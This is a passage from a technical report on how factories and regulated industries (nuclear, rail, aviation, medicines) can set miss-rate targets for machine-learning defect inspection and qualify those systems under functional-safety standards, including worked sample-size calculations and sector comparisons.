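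People usually remain as supervisors. See and colleagues warn that automation can turn an active inspector into a passive monitor, who watches the machine and spot-checks its results, and whose attention is likely to lapse further in this role. The spot checks are also unlikely to reveal a miss, for the same reason that tearing down passed parts seldom does. According to EPRI Journal, nuclear regulators support the current uses that keep analysts involved, but analysis with no human review would need substantial additional evidence and changes to the regulations.

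## Functional safety and the safety of the intended functionality

The lower a model's miss rate has to be, the more evidence it needs before it can inspect parts alone. The sample-size formula gives the number of test defects that would support a limit such as 1%, but not whether 1% is low enough. Engineers who build reactor shutdown systems and train brakes set such limits by working backwards from the harm that people will tolerate. Their discipline is **functional safety**, and its basic standard is IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC).

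### What IEC 61508 was built for

The standard covers electrical and electronic systems that carry out a **safety function**, an action that puts or keeps equipment in a safe state. For example, a shutdown system measures the pressure in a chemical reactor and closes a valve if the pressure rises too high.

An inspection system can fail because a component breaks, which engineers call a random hardware failure. Nobody can predict when a particular relay will break, but large numbers of relays fail at a fairly steady rate, so engineers can calculate the probability of failure. A systematic failure comes from a mistake in the design, manufacture or procedures, such as a wrong pressure limit in the software. It recurs in the same circumstances until somebody corrects the mistake. Functional safety began with hardware failures and moved towards systematic ones as software took over safety functions,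 according to ISO/IEC TR 5469, which the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024).

Engineers calculate a failure probability for hardware. For software, they mostly rely on a process of written requirements, reviews and tests that becomes stricter as the risk grows. Aviation makes the same division, and its software guidelines deliberately avoid failure probabilities (Pai, 2025, *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*).

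A learned model's failure to flag a cracked part doesn't fit well as either a random hardware failure or a systematic failure. The hardware has run the model correctly. The miss looks systematic, because a frozen model always gives the same answer for the same image. But engineers usually guard against systematic failures by checking software against its specification, and nobody can specify how a crack looks in every image. TR 5469 notes that the choice of training data takes the place of a specification, which leaves engineers with no individual requirements to trace. They also can't fix one weakness in isolation, because retraining can change how the model handles other images.

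Pai treats the inputs as random. The model's answer to each image is fixed, but the images arrive unpredictably, so the model's failure probability is the total probability of the inputs it gets wrong. Pai enters this "insufficient performance" in a fault tree, a diagram of how smaller failures combine into a dangerous one, and acknowledges that this departs from convention. The departure seems justified for inspection, because the miss rate is a probability of this kind.

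### A defective part as a demand

In functional safety, a **demand** is an event that requires the safety function to act. For the reactor it is a rise in pressure, and for an inspection system it is the arrival of a defective part. The miss rate therefore corresponds to the **probability of failure on demand**, which IEC 61508 uses to define four **safety integrity levels** (SILs) for functions that rarely have to act.

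| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Factor by which the function reduces risk | Known defects to catch, without a miss, for 95% confidence of being below the band's upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1% to 10% | 10 to 100 | 29 |
| SIL 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 100 to 1,000 | 299 |
| SIL 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 1,000 to 10,000 | 2,995 |
| SIL 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 10,000 to 100,000 | 29,956 |

The level that a function needs depends on the risk. Suppose that 10% of the illustrative factory's escapes cause a serious accident. Without inspection, its 100 defective parts a year would cause ten accidents. Suppose also that the company and its regulator will tolerate 0.02 accidents a year, or one in 50 years. Inspection then has to reduce accidents by a factor of 500. If D is the number of defective parts a year, h the share of escapes that cause an accident and T the tolerated number of accidents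 a year, the miss rate can be at most

m = T / (D × h) = 0.02 / (100 × 0.1) = 0.2%.

A 0.002 probability of missing a defect falls in the SIL 2 band. To show with 95% confidence that the probability is no higher than this, the system has to catch 1,497 known defects without a miss, and that many defects would take 15 years to collect.

Of the inputs, h is probably the hardest to defend, because accident records leave out escapes that did no harm. If half of all escapes caused accidents, the limit would be 0.04% and the test would need 7,488 defects.

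T is a judgement about what people should accept. TR 5469 describes tolerable risk as the level accepted in a given context, based on the current state of the art, and lists several principles for setting it. A French one requires only that a new system be at least as good overall as the one it replaces, which is a much easier test for a factory replacing human inspectors. Sandia's inspectors missed 15% of defective parts, so a model that missed 10% would pass. But in the illustrative factory, that model would let through ten defective parts and cause about one accident a year, 50 times the tolerated number.

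### Making fewer defects

If the factory improves its process and makes 10 defective parts a year instead of 100, the tolerable miss rate rises to 2% and the test needs only 149 defects. Cutting defects tenfold therefore improves safety as much as cutting the miss rate tenfold, and it is often easier to demonstrate.

However, the factory now produces test defects ten times more slowly, so collecting 149 of them still takes 15 years. The zero-miss test needs about 3/m defects, and at D defects a year these take

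3 / (m × D) = 3h / T

years to collect. D cancels out. The improvement shortens the test only if the engineers can get defects from elsewhere, for instance from an archive that predates it. Such an archive may contain mostly the kind of defect that the improvement eliminated.

The factory also has to show that defects have become rarer and will stay rare. If it finds ten defects in a year, the 95% upper bound on the long-run rate is about 17 a year, which lowers the tolerable miss rate from 2% to 1.2%. If a worn tool then brings back the old rate of 100 a year, a system that misses 2% will cause 0.2 accidents a year, ten times the limit. A factory whose safety argument relies on defects being rare therefore needs an alarm on the production process as well as on the inspection system.

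### An aircraft example

Pai makes a similar calculation for a camera system that looks for "No Entry" signs while an aircraft taxis and warns the crew. The aircraft's safety assessment allows the system to fail to confirm a sign at most twice in 10,000 taxi operations. The system takes 12 images of each sign and confirms the sign if the model detects it in at least six. Pai calculates that the system can meet the safety limit if the model misses the sign in up to 12.4% of images, and sets the requirement at 10%.

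This generous allowance assumes that the 12 images are independent trials, which is as doubtful here as for the 18 views of a Bosch needle. If every miss came from a sign so faded that the model missed it in all 12 images, the allowance would fall to 0.02% of images, about one six-hundredth as many.

### Where the analogy strains

IEC 61508 applies the probabilities in the table to functions that are needed no more than once a year. For functions needed more often, it limits dangerous failures per hour, and SIL 1 allows at most one per 100,000 hours. The illustrative factory has 100 demands a year. With a miss rate of 0.2%, a defective part escapes about every 44,000 hours, which is too often even for SIL 1. If only accidents count as dangerous failures, there is one about every 440,000 hours, which is within SIL 1. The same system can therefore be SIL 2, SIL 1 or neither, depending on whether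 the limit is per demand or per hour and on what counts as a failure, so a miss rate stated with its bound is less ambiguous than a SIL.

Hardware also fails differently from a model. A broken sensor stays broken until somebody notices, so engineers can lower its probability of failure on demand by testing it more often. Frequent checks don't reduce a model's misses, but they do catch faults in the rest of the inspection system sooner. Suppose that about once a year the camera develops a fault that makes the system pass everything, and that nobody notices until the next check with known defects. With weekly checks, the fault would last half a week on average and let through about 1% of the year's defects, five times the allowance of 0.2%. Checks every eight hours would reduce the figure to 0.05%, and holding parts until the next successful check would prevent these misses.

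Adding a second copy is another standard remedy for hardware failures because two sensors seldom fail at the same time, but a second copy of a frozen model misses the same defects as the first, given the same input.

Finally, unlike the reactor's shutdown system, which protects people from the reactor, the inspection system protects people from a part that may fail years later in another country. An assessor might therefore treat inspection as a matter for the quality department rather than as a safety function. One advantage of this distance is that a factory can nearly always hold a suspect part safely, whereas stopping a reactor can be dangerous.

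### Safety without a fault

Carmakers encountered the gap in IEC 61508 before most factories did. A driver-assistance camera can fail to recognise a pedestrian in low sun without a broken component or programming error. ISO 21448, published in its current form in 2022, covers this problem under the name **safety of the intended functionality** (SOTIF). The aim is freedom from unreasonable risk when a system works as built but isn't good enough.

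Engineers who use ISO 21448 sort scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether anybody knows about them. The table applies this to inspection.

| | Known | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous | A hairline crack that the system has missed in tests because of glare | A type of defect that the line has never made and the system would pass |
| Not hazardous | A deep scratch that the system reliably flags | A new type of defect that the system would flag anyway |

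Engineers look for unknown hazardous scenarios, then improve the system or restrict its use so that the known ones become harmless. They can show that any remaining unknown scenarios are rare enough, but never that none remain.

Much of the search is for **triggering conditions**, the specific circumstances that expose a weakness. Low sun is one example for the driver-assistance camera. For inspection, examples include glare on polished metal and a crack tilted a few degrees from the X-ray beam. Oak Ridge's experiments, which changed the probe, the beam angle and the image preparation one at a time, are a good model for finding these conditions.

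The engineers also set an **acceptance criterion**, which states how much risk may remain, and a **validation target**, which states the evidence needed to show that the system meets the criterion. In the illustrative factory, the criterion is 0.02 accidents a year and the target is 1,497 defects caught without a miss. Meeting the target is sufficient only if those defects are a random sample of future ones, and they may not be if the sample leaves out unknown scenarios.

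Suppose, as in the earlier estimate, that 3% of future defects will be of new types. If the system catches every familiar defect, it can miss at most one in 15 of the new ones and keep its overall miss rate within 0.2%. To show that, it would have to catch all of 44 defects of types it had never seen. If the factory makes only ten defective parts a year and can accept a miss rate of 2%, the system could miss two thirds of the new ones. Lowering the prevalence of defects therefore also protects against types that nobody has thought of.

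### What carries over from cars

ISO wrote the standard for road vehicles, so a factory can't claim conformity for its inspection line, but it can use the method. Sorting scenarios, searching for triggering conditions and fixing the acceptance criterion before the test work as well for weld inspection as for pedestrian detection. A factory even has some advantages, because it controls the lighting and the position of the part, which makes its operating domain much narrower than a road vehicle's, and it can stop the line without endangering anyone.

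Validating a system by using it, as engineers do with self-driving cars, works badly for inspection. When a test car fails to detect a pedestrian, the safety driver usually notices, so engineers can drive for a long time and count the failures. Nobody sees an inspection system miss a crack, so the factory has to search for these misses deliberately.

According to Sahu and Carlan, the standard also gives no practical guidance on collecting test datasets, though it requires them to approximate the real world well.

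### Standards for learned components

Virkonnen reports in *Assurance in a connected world* that IEC 61508's software committee agreed in July 2019 to at least clarify whether the standard banned AI, and to prepare guidance if it did not. ISO and the IEC then worked together on the document that became TR 5469.

TR 5469 is a report, so it describes methods without requiring them. It classifies AI technology by whether the existing safety standards are sufficient. Class I technology can meet those standards. Class II needs additional methods, such as extra testing, to reduce risk enough. For Class III, no adequate methods are known. Parts of a neural network can fall into different classes. Engineers can review the software libraries that run it as Class I, but the trained model is more likely to be Class II or III.

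The report also grades how AI is used. The top grade, A1, is for AI that is part of a safety function and can make decisions automatically. A model that inspects alone or filters parts would be in this grade, because it passes parts that no person sees. A lower grade, C, includes AI that provides extra risk reduction and whose failure is not critical. A model used as a second reader qualifies for C only if human inspection already meets the target without it. Few factories could show that people alone miss less than 0.2% of defects, so a second reader will often be more critical than it seems. Except in the lowest grade, where the AI can't affect the safety function, the report allows only models that have stopped learning before use.

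Its advice on testing is consistent with the calculation above. The target failure rate and the required confidence should determine the size of a test set, and a single performance figure can hide safety problems.

ISO/PAS 8800 is a 2024 specification for AI in road vehicles. According to *Taming Silent Failures* (2025), it builds on ISO 26262, the automotive counterpart to IEC 61508, and emphasises processes for managing the risks of learned systems, including unpredictable behaviour on inputs unlike their training data. Factories can borrow ideas from it, as they can from ISO 21448.

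The ISO/IEC TS 22440 series is more relevant to inspection because it isn't limited to vehicles. It is meant to turn the subject matter of TR 5469 into requirements. *Artificial intelligence*, a page on Part 1 from the German standards body DIN, says engineers should use it together with the functional safety standards that apply to their product. The series was still unfinished in 2026. The comment period on the committee draft of Part 3, which contains worked examples, closed that April (ISO/IEC, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*).

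IEC 61508, whose current edition dates from 2010, is also being revised. Voting on the third edition closed on 13 November 2026, according to IEC (2026), and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date.

### Can a learned component have a SIL?

The draft third edition, which the British standards body BSI published for comment as *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, applies to Class I algorithms, and to Class II algorithms in combination with TS 22440. It does not cover Class III algorithms, although the hardware that runs them can have a SIL. It also gives no final SIL to any part of a safety function, learned or not, so strictly a model can't have a SIL of its own. The dispute is over whether a safety function that depends on a model can have one, and what evidence would justify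 it.

Peleska, Brüning and colleagues (2023), in *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks*, argue that a driverless freight train can rely on cameras and learned models to detect obstacles. The learned models would only interpret the images, and conventional software, certified in the usual way, would control the train. Three modules, each with two channels, would have to agree, and any disagreement would put the train into a safe state. For trains travelling at up to 120 km/h, they calculate a rate of dangerous failures below one in ten million hours, which meets SIL 3.

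Their calculation assumes that the channels fail independently. Under the same assumption, three inspection models that each miss 12% of defects would together miss less than 0.2%, and a factory could test each model on a few dozen defects. But models that share a camera or training images are unlikely to fail independently, so the factory would have to test the combination on all 1,497 defects.

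Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, a more sceptical commentary on TR 5469, considers it an open question how engineers can verify and validate learned subsystems in safety-critical applications. The National Academies conclude that learned perception will never be perfect and that system design has to allow for its errors. On this view, a SIL implies both a low failure rate and that engineers have used a disciplined process to remove design errors. Such a process requires a specification, which a learned model doesn't have.

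One way to avoid the dispute is to base the safety claim on something other than the model. *Taming Silent Failures* proposes a separate monitor that engineers can verify by ordinary means and that puts the system into a safe state when the AI component misbehaves. In a factory, automatic checks on camera settings and image quality could serve as such a monitor, but they would not detect a miss when the image looked normal. If bad imaging caused half of a system's misses and the monitor caught all of those, a 2% miss rate would fall only to 1%.

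The sceptics are right that no published standard yet gives a factory the requirements it would need to claim a SIL for learned inspection. But their objection is weaker for inspection than for driving, because a factory can state its operating domain precisely and can measure a miss rate if it has enough defects. Measuring the miss rate takes tens or hundreds of defects at SIL 1 or the upper end of SIL 2, where a case for treating the model as Class II seems plausible. At SIL 3 it takes thousands, which most factories will not have, whatever the standards eventually allow.

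Some practitioners want standards for the more basic reason that some developers test AI systems too casually. In *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI*, Kindermann (2025), who heads functional safety at the sensor manufacturer Pepperl+Fuchs, describes people who put some data into a system and cheer if it behaves nicely, and would ask them about their requirements, version control and proof that the concept works. Kindermann also expects that anyone who uses AI for safety today would have to justify that choice after an accident, and that one day anyone who doesn't use it could have to do the same.

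A buyer who sees "SIL 2" in the brochure for an inspection system should check what the rating covers. It may cover only the computer that runs the model, and a computer that almost never fails can still run a model that misses one crack in ten.

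## How inspection systems are qualified in nuclear power, rail, aviation and medicines

Some industries approve inspection systems without giving them a SIL. European nuclear plants use **qualification**, in which an independent body reviews the evidence that a system can find the defects that matter, tests the system, and certifies it if it passes. Railways, airlines and medicine makers have their own approval rules, mostly written for human inspectors or conventional machines, and are now deciding how to handle learned models.

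### Nuclear power: a target set by crack growth

A Swedish plant was the first to use machine learning in a qualified ultrasonic inspection. Swedish regulations require plants to inspect reactor pressure vessels and other important components with qualified systems, and the Swedish nuclear power companies' *PBM2 Qualification Scheme for Qualification of NDE Systems in Sweden* (2021) describes how these systems are qualified. The plant operator is responsible for the inspection, and an accredited laboratory carries it out. The Swedish Qualification Centre (SQC) judges the laboratory's system. The national regulator approves SQC, reviews its technical instructions and hears appeals against its decisions.

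The system has to find defects down to a **detection target**. To set it, engineers take the largest defect the component can safely contain, subtract the growth they expect before the next inspection, and often subtract a margin for measurement error. Suppose a pipe is safe with a crack up to 10 mm deep, cracks grow 4 mm between inspections, and the measurement may be wrong by 1 mm. The detection target is then 5 mm. If the plant inspected twice as often and cracks grew steadily, the target would rise to 7 mm, and cracks of that size are easier to find.

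*Qualification Process* (Hjern, 2022) sets out SQC's general rules, which are not specific to machine learning. A demonstration of an inspection procedure should generally include at least 10 defects, and the procedure must reveal all of those at or above the target. False calls can number at most a fifth of the defects. Data analysts take a separate blind test, in which they must find at least 80% of the defects, or all of them if there are fewer than 10. They fail if they miss any defect as large as the largest acceptable one.

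This is a weak statistical test, since a procedure that missed one defect in ten would pass about 35% of the time. The Swedish scheme is based on an earlier edition of ENIQ's *European Methodology for Qualification of Non-Destructive Testing* (2026), which accepts that a statistical demonstration is not always practical because it needs too many defects. The methodology therefore relies heavily on a **technical justification**, a document that combines physical reasoning, computer models, laboratory results and experience from other plants.

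The justification extends a few test results to many other defects. The test pieces normally include the defects that are physically hardest to detect, such as a crack tilted away from the ultrasonic beam. If the system finds those, engineers can argue from the physics that it will find easier ones. This argument works for a procedure that compares signal strength with a limit, but a learned model may find a tilted crack and miss a larger, better-placed one because that crack looks unlike the model's training examples. The network that Koskinen and colleagues trained on a crack missed a notch of the same size.

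ENIQ considers qualification impossible if the plant can't specify the types and positions of the defects it is looking for. A certificate therefore covers a stated list of defects and gives no assurance about types nobody anticipated.

### What changes for a learned model

ENIQ's Recommended Practice 13, its 2021 guide to machine learning, keeps this structure but gives experiments more weight than physical reasoning. Developers must freeze the model before qualification. They also need separate data sets for training the model, monitoring its training and measuring its final performance. The technical justification has to show that these sets are independent and that the training data covers the inspection target, and explain how the developers used any simulated flaws. It should also estimate how much the model's performance would change with different training data, for example by training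 several versions on different parts of the data.

In a conventional qualification, inspectors first demonstrate the procedure in an open trial, where they may know the flaws and have to explain their results. A blind trial then tests the inspectors. For a learned model, ENIQ recommends a single blind trial, because the model does most of what the procedure and the inspector used to do separately. The trial can include flaws smaller than the detection target to show how much margin the model has, without requiring the model to find them. It should also treat types of flaw that were rare in the training data as worst cases, even if a person could easily detect them.

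The criterion may be that the model finds every flaw at or above the target, but the guide sets no minimum number of flaws.

The 2026 edition of the general methodology adds the guide to its list of recommended practices, but the two are not fully consistent. Under the methodology, a procedure is unsuitable for qualification if it does not describe every decision step in full, because the result could then depend too much on the expert who interprets the data. Nobody can write out a neural network's decision steps in a form that an assessor could follow. The guide treats the frozen model as ordinary inspection software, which removes the dependence on a particular expert because the same scan always gets the same answer. But without written steps, an assessor still loses a way to predict how the procedure will handle a flaw outside the test.

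The guide also allows qualification without a practical trial in some cases, for example if plants have already used the model in similar settings and can show that its input data has not changed. The second condition is hard to meet, because in the Oak Ridge experiments a different beam angle or a missed step in preparing the images was enough to make a network find nothing.

A qualification certificate identifies the procedure or equipment, the criteria the assessors used, and any limits. For example, it may cover finding flaws but not measuring them. The regulator decides separately whether to permit the system's use, with the certificate as evidence.

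### Ringhals

The Ringhals plant first used a machine learning model in a qualified inspection on 3 June 2025, according to ASNT, the American Society for Nondestructive Testing. Wesdyne carried out the inspection, using the model as a filter to find flaws in the openings in the reactor's lid. The Finnish company Trueflaw and EPRI developed the system, and SQC issued the qualification.

The developers trained the model on scans of components from cancelled or decommissioned plants, and added virtual flaws for variety (EPRI Journal). Ringhals had no test pieces of its own, so EPRI sent mock-ups it had made for American plants, which SQC examined and approved for the test. The United States has its own qualification rules for these openings, which the standards body ASME approved in May 2020 as a supplement to its inspection code (NEA (2022)).

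Sweden kept both the open and the blind qualification. In the blind part, after the model had found every flaw, the analysts took their own test with access to both the areas it had flagged and the full data, and all of them passed.

EPRI Journal does not give the number of flaws. If there were only ten, the model's perfect score would be compatible with a miss rate of up to 26%, although the technical justification would add to the evidence. The test showed that analysts can recognise real flaws among the areas the model flags, but not whether they would find a flaw the model missed, because it missed none. Such a flaw would probably go undetected, since analysts now rely on the model to screen the data.

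The model may still be better than human analysts. Sanquist and Harrison (2021), in *Human Factors of Encoded Ultrasonic Examinations in Nuclear Power Plants*, report that analysts at two American plants, Shearon Harris and Palisades, missed flaws that were clearly visible when others reviewed the recorded data. The reviewers had the advantage of hindsight, as with Volkswagen's battery scans, but fatigue and distraction could plausibly cause such misses, and neither affects a model.

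American inspection companies can already develop procedures that include EPRI's model and seek to qualify them under the ASME code (EPRI). In 2025 Elen described such systems as nearly able to pass the American tests for reactor lids. In June 2026 Pacific Northwest National Laboratory was still evaluating a screening tool for the American regulator (PNNL, 2026).

Certification of inspectors has not kept up either. ASNT's *Certifying the Human in the Age of the Algorithm* acknowledges that certification schemes were not designed for software that helps inspectors interpret data or interprets it for them. Testing the analysts together with the model, as SQC did, is a sensible response, but the test should include some flaws that the model does not flag.

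### Rail: Deutsche Bahn's underfloor robot

Deutsche Bahn has had less earlier work to build on. Through a project called ARGO (Autonomous Inspection of Rolling Stock), its long-distance subsidiary, DB Fernverkehr, wants to automate part of the visual inspection of its high-speed trains, which workers now do after the trains have run a set distance. *Safety Considerations for Use of Artificial Intelligence in Train Maintenance* (Walter and Hegemann, 2024) describes a robot that drives under a parked train with five cameras, one on an arm that can turn and tilt. At the time, the company had tested a prototype that workers steered from a tablet, and was developing a version that would drive and take pictures by itself.

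Software would then look for damage such as cracks, dents and torn electrical connections. The company considers it infeasible to collect and label enough defective examples, so it favours anomaly detection.

A railway company that changes how it maintains trains must follow EU Regulation 402/2013 on risk assessment. It must define the system, list the hazards and show that it controls each one that is not clearly negligible. The regulation allows three ways to show this, and DB Fernverkehr tried all of them: following an accepted code of practice, comparing the system with a similar one already in use, and estimating the risk directly.

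It began with codes of practice. For the conventional software, it considered ISO 13849-1, a standard for machinery controls, but found it not specific enough and chose EN 50716, which covers software in signalling and on trains. ARGO is neither a signalling system nor on-board software, but the company's safety department regards it as comparable because the robot in effect acts as a sensor that checks the train at fixed intervals. The supplier must follow the rules for the SIL that the company assigns, and an independent assessor checks that it has.

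The company found no adequate rulebook for the learned model. A research institute searched for general rulebooks and for those specific to the car, medical, aviation and rail industries. Many were still under development, and the published ones covered only parts of the problem.

The company then looked for a system to compare ARGO with, but found none that had replaced people in this kind of inspection and had a long record of use. The Finnish company VR FleetCare has a scanner that detects loose bolts and broken springs, and Swiss Federal Railways runs a train that inspects track for defects, but both only assist inspectors.

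The remaining option was to estimate the risk directly. The company and the research institute wrote their safety requirements in **goal structuring notation**, a tree diagram that splits a safety goal into narrower goals until each branch ends in a requirement that can be supported with evidence. For example, the goal of reliable labels might branch into requirements that qualified maintenance staff do the labelling, that they follow a written guide, and that the company measures how often they agree. DB Fernverkehr drew up such trees for twelve subjects, including data quality, image coverage, testing and monitoring. The full trees are unpublished.

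The published excerpts contain some good rules. Labellers can mark an image "uncertain" instead of choosing between good and defective. If the supplier uses synthetic defects for both training and testing, it should generate the two sets by different methods.

The trees also have to cover the robot's working conditions, which combine in too many ways to test them all. Eight factors, such as lighting, dirt and camera angle, with four settings each give 65,536 combinations. Walter and Hegemann suggest testing every pair of settings at least once, which takes only a few dozen combinations, because one or two factors caused many of the failures in studies of software. This is an efficient way to find weaknesses, but one image per combination gives almost no information about the miss rate for that combination. A learned model may also fail only when three factors coincide, which testing pairs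 can miss.

Laying out an argument as a tree makes its gaps easier to see but does not strengthen the evidence. If a box in the tree requires adequate detection of cracks, it still needs a numerical threshold for "adequate" and enough cracks to test whether the system meets it.

### The shadow experiment

For that number, DB Fernverkehr used the French principle, also included in the railway standards, that a new system must be at least as good as the old one. The company plans a shadow experiment in which ARGO and a human inspector examine the same trains for a set period. It would then compare their misses with a defined ground truth.

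It is unsettled whether defects that only the machine finds may make up for defects that only the person finds. Suppose the experiment had these invented results.

| Defect | Found only by ARGO | Found only by the person |
|---|---|---|
| Damaged paint and loose covers | 9 | 1 |
| Cracks in the bogie | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 9 | 4 |

ARGO missed five fewer defects than the person, so it passes if all defects count equally. Walter and Hegemann mention an alternative rule, under which extra detections can offset misses only between functions with the same SIL. ARGO would then fail, because it missed three bogie cracks that the person found and found no extra cracks to offset them. Walter and Hegemann leave the choice of rule to future research.

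The stricter rule seems clearly better, because finding more loose covers does not make a train with a cracked bogie any safer. A more exact version would multiply each miss by the chance that it causes an accident and compare the totals, but the company would have to estimate those chances from very few accidents.

Defects that both the person and the machine miss add equally to both miss counts, so they don't affect the difference between the counts. If the company checks every case where the two disagree, it can learn which misses fewer defects without finding every defect, but it can't learn either one's true miss rate this way.

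The experiment will still include few serious defects, because real breakages are rare. To show with 95% confidence that ARGO misses fewer than 1% of the cracks that the current inspection catches, the company would need 299 such cracks, and ARGO would have to find them all. A few months of ordinary inspections will mostly compare ARGO and the current inspection on minor damage. Attaching damaged components to trains that are out of service would provide more cases, and the company already lists deliberate damage as a way to make synthetic data.

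The human performance used in the comparison is also uncertain. Walter and Hegemann find it hard to quantify how well people perform in railway maintenance, and existing research applies only in part. Inspectors may also look more carefully than usual when they know a machine is checking the same train. This would make the test harder for ARGO, which is safer than making it too easy.

### Aviation: approval of the method

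Aviation authorities mostly approve an inspection as part of the aircraft's maintenance. The manufacturer specifies what to inspect, how and how often, and the authority approves the inspections essential for safety. American rules require maintenance staff to use the methods in the manufacturer's instructions or others acceptable to the FAA. A learned detector can therefore enter service if the manufacturer adds it to the instructions or the authority accepts it as an alternative.

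In aviation, as in nuclear power, the required detection level comes from calculations of crack growth. The evidence that a method meets it is usually a probability of detection (POD) study on cracked specimens. But a method can be approved without independent testing of the people who use it, as happened with the PW4000 engine inspections.

In 2024 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published guidance for models that assist people or work alongside them, with damage detection in X-ray, ultrasonic and thermal images as one example. EASA expects developers to define the operating domain, account for their data and freeze the model before approval. In November 2025 it proposed more detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. The FAA's 2024 roadmap separates models that are frozen before use from models that keep learning, and favours starting with lower-risk applications.

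EASA's 2024 guidance and the FAA's roadmap cover how to develop and assure a model. Neither sets a miss rate for damage detection, so an applicant still has to derive one from the strength of the part.

### Medicines: as good as a person

A glass particle in an injected medicine can harm a patient, and a cracked vial can let bacteria in. European manufacturing rules require companies to inspect every filled container, and allow a company to use machines if it shows they are at least as good as manual inspection. The company also has to run defective samples through the machine before each batch and at intervals during it. The company does its own validation, and government inspectors review the evidence when they visit the factory.

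The traditional way to compare a machine with human inspectors comes from a method that Julius Knapp and Harold Kushner published in 1980. Several people inspect the same set of containers, typically for a total of 50 inspections per container. Containers that they reject at least 70% of the time form the "reject zone". The machine passes if it rejects containers in this zone at least as often as people do, without rejecting too many good ones.

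This measures the human baseline properly, but it leaves out the harder defects. Suppose a test set has 100 defective vials. People reject 60 of them 90% of the time and the other 40 half of the time, so on average they catch 74. A machine that catches 57 of the 60 and none of the 40 passes because its rate in the reject zone is better, although it misses 43 defective vials and people miss 26. A manufacturer can avoid this by also comparing results on the defects that people often miss.

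In July 2025 the European Commission published a draft Annex 22 to these manufacturing rules, the first part devoted to AI, and took comments until October 2025. It will bind manufacturers only if the Commission adopts a final version. The draft covers models in critical uses, which would include vial inspection. It allows only frozen models that always give the same output for the same input, and it excludes generative AI from these uses.

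The draft's test requirements resemble ENIQ's in several ways. Nobody may use the test data to develop the model, and the company must control who can see it. Experts or laboratory tests must verify the labels, and the draft discourages using generative AI to make test data. The model must perform at least as well as the process it replaces, so the company has to measure that process first. The company can set separate acceptance criteria for subgroups, such as a stricter limit for cracks than for scratches on the cap.

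### The sectors compared

The table compares the rules and plans described above. The entries for medicines combine the existing rules with the draft annex.

| | Nuclear (Sweden) | Rail (ARGO) | Aviation | Medicines (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required detection level | Every test flaw at or above a size derived from crack growth | At least as good as human inspectors | Reliable detection of a crack size used to set inspection intervals | At least as good as manual inspection |
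| Source of test defects | Manufactured flaws in test pieces, some of them secret | Trains in service, plus synthetic defects | Cracked specimens | Containers with known defects |
| After retraining | The qualification body assesses the change | The supplier needs a change-management plan | The developer must show that the changed model still meets its approval | The company retests the model or justifies not doing so |
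| Who may overrule the system | Qualified analysts decide on every flagged area | Not yet settled in public | The authorised inspector | Staff who review the output, and the person who releases the batch |

Nuclear power and aviation base their requirements on the size of defect that would be dangerous, whereas the railway and medicine makers base theirs on how well people already inspect. The human standard is easier to set, but if the human inspection is poor, a new system can be just as poor and still qualify. A factory could use both standards by requiring a new system to beat the old inspection and to meet a limit based on the harm a missed defect could cause.

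Getting enough test defects is a problem in all these industries. The nuclear industry shares them, so that a Swedish plant could use American mock-ups. Factories that make similar products could also share a set of defective parts, which an independent body would hold and keep secret. This would save a lot, since each factory would otherwise need hundreds of defects of its own.

All four sectors include a person in the decision, but a person who sees only flagged data can dismiss a flag and cannot catch a defect that the system missed. A safer rule would let any person reject a part that the system passed, but require a second inspection method before anyone releases a part that it flagged. Under that rule, nobody could have passed the PW4000 blades just by attributing a warm spot to paint.

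### What retraining does to an approval

ENIQ's certificates for procedures and equipment have no expiry date, but they apply only to the version that the qualification body assessed. ENIQ asks operators to submit every technical change to the body, which may extend the certificate to the changed version if it is satisfied that performance has not been affected, or ask for further checks. Only changes that can't conceivably matter, such as corrections to the wording of a procedure, are exempt from assessment.

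SQC repeats the relevant parts of the test after a minor change but requires a new qualification after an extensive one. Hjern lists changed evaluation criteria as an example of an extensive change. A model's parameters are in effect its evaluation criteria, and retraining can alter all of them, so even retraining with only a few added images would seem to require a new qualification.

Trueflaw's updated weld model caught more flaws than the previous version but made more false calls (Elen and colleagues), so a plant that had qualified the April 2025 version would have had a different inspection system in June. Pacific Northwest also planned to study whether such models need retraining for individual sites. If they do, each site would have its own model to qualify.

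Frequent retraining also uses up test pieces. SQC keeps the flaws in its blind pieces secret, and when a system fails, SQC's report may not suggest how to correct the problem. Inspectors who fail can try again only once within a year. Hjern gives no such limit for procedures, although a laboratory that fails has to show that it has improved its technique. New software versions are easy to produce, and a model that misses 10% of flaws would pass at least one of three ten-flaw tests about 72% of the time. A qualification body that accepts learned models should therefore record every attempt and make each further test larger.

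ENIQ describes one way to keep training a model without losing the qualification, though it leaves such schemes outside the scope of its guide. The plant inspects with the frozen, qualified model while a second copy learns from the new inspection data. The plant may not use the second model's results in its inspections, but can submit that model as the next version. If the second model flags a crack that the qualified one passed, however, the plant can hardly ignore it. The plant should at least agree in advance that a qualified analyst will examine any such area.

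The draft Annex 22 covers changes to the model, the surrounding system, the process and the physical objects that the model inspects. A new vial supplier could therefore require a retest even if the software had not changed. This approach fits the evidence on distribution shift better than a rule that covers only software versions.

### Where the EU AI Act applies

The EU's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, places its strictest requirements for permitted systems on those it classes as high-risk. These include safety components of products covered by certain EU laws, if the product needs an outside assessment, and systems for uses on a separate list, such as safety components in the supply of electricity. It is not always obvious whether an inspection model counts as a safety component, because it doesn't control the reactor or the train but its failure can endanger people.

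Walter and Hegemann reported in December 2024 that there was no final agreement on whether ARGO was a high-risk or a limited-risk system under the EU AI Act. The Act covers rail vehicles and aircraft mainly through their own sectors' rules, but ARGO is workshop equipment that inspects trains, not part of one. A model that screens reactor inspections might fall under the Act's entry for electricity supply. Medicines are not on the Act's list of products, so a vial inspection system isn't high-risk merely because of what it inspects.

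DB Fernverkehr included the Act's requirements for high-risk systems in its own safety requirements, regardless of the eventual classification. The Act's requirements cover data governance, technical documentation, record-keeping and instructions for use. The company found that the Act lacks the technical detail needed to show that a model is safe, so a high-risk classification would add legal duties but would not specify how many cracks to test.
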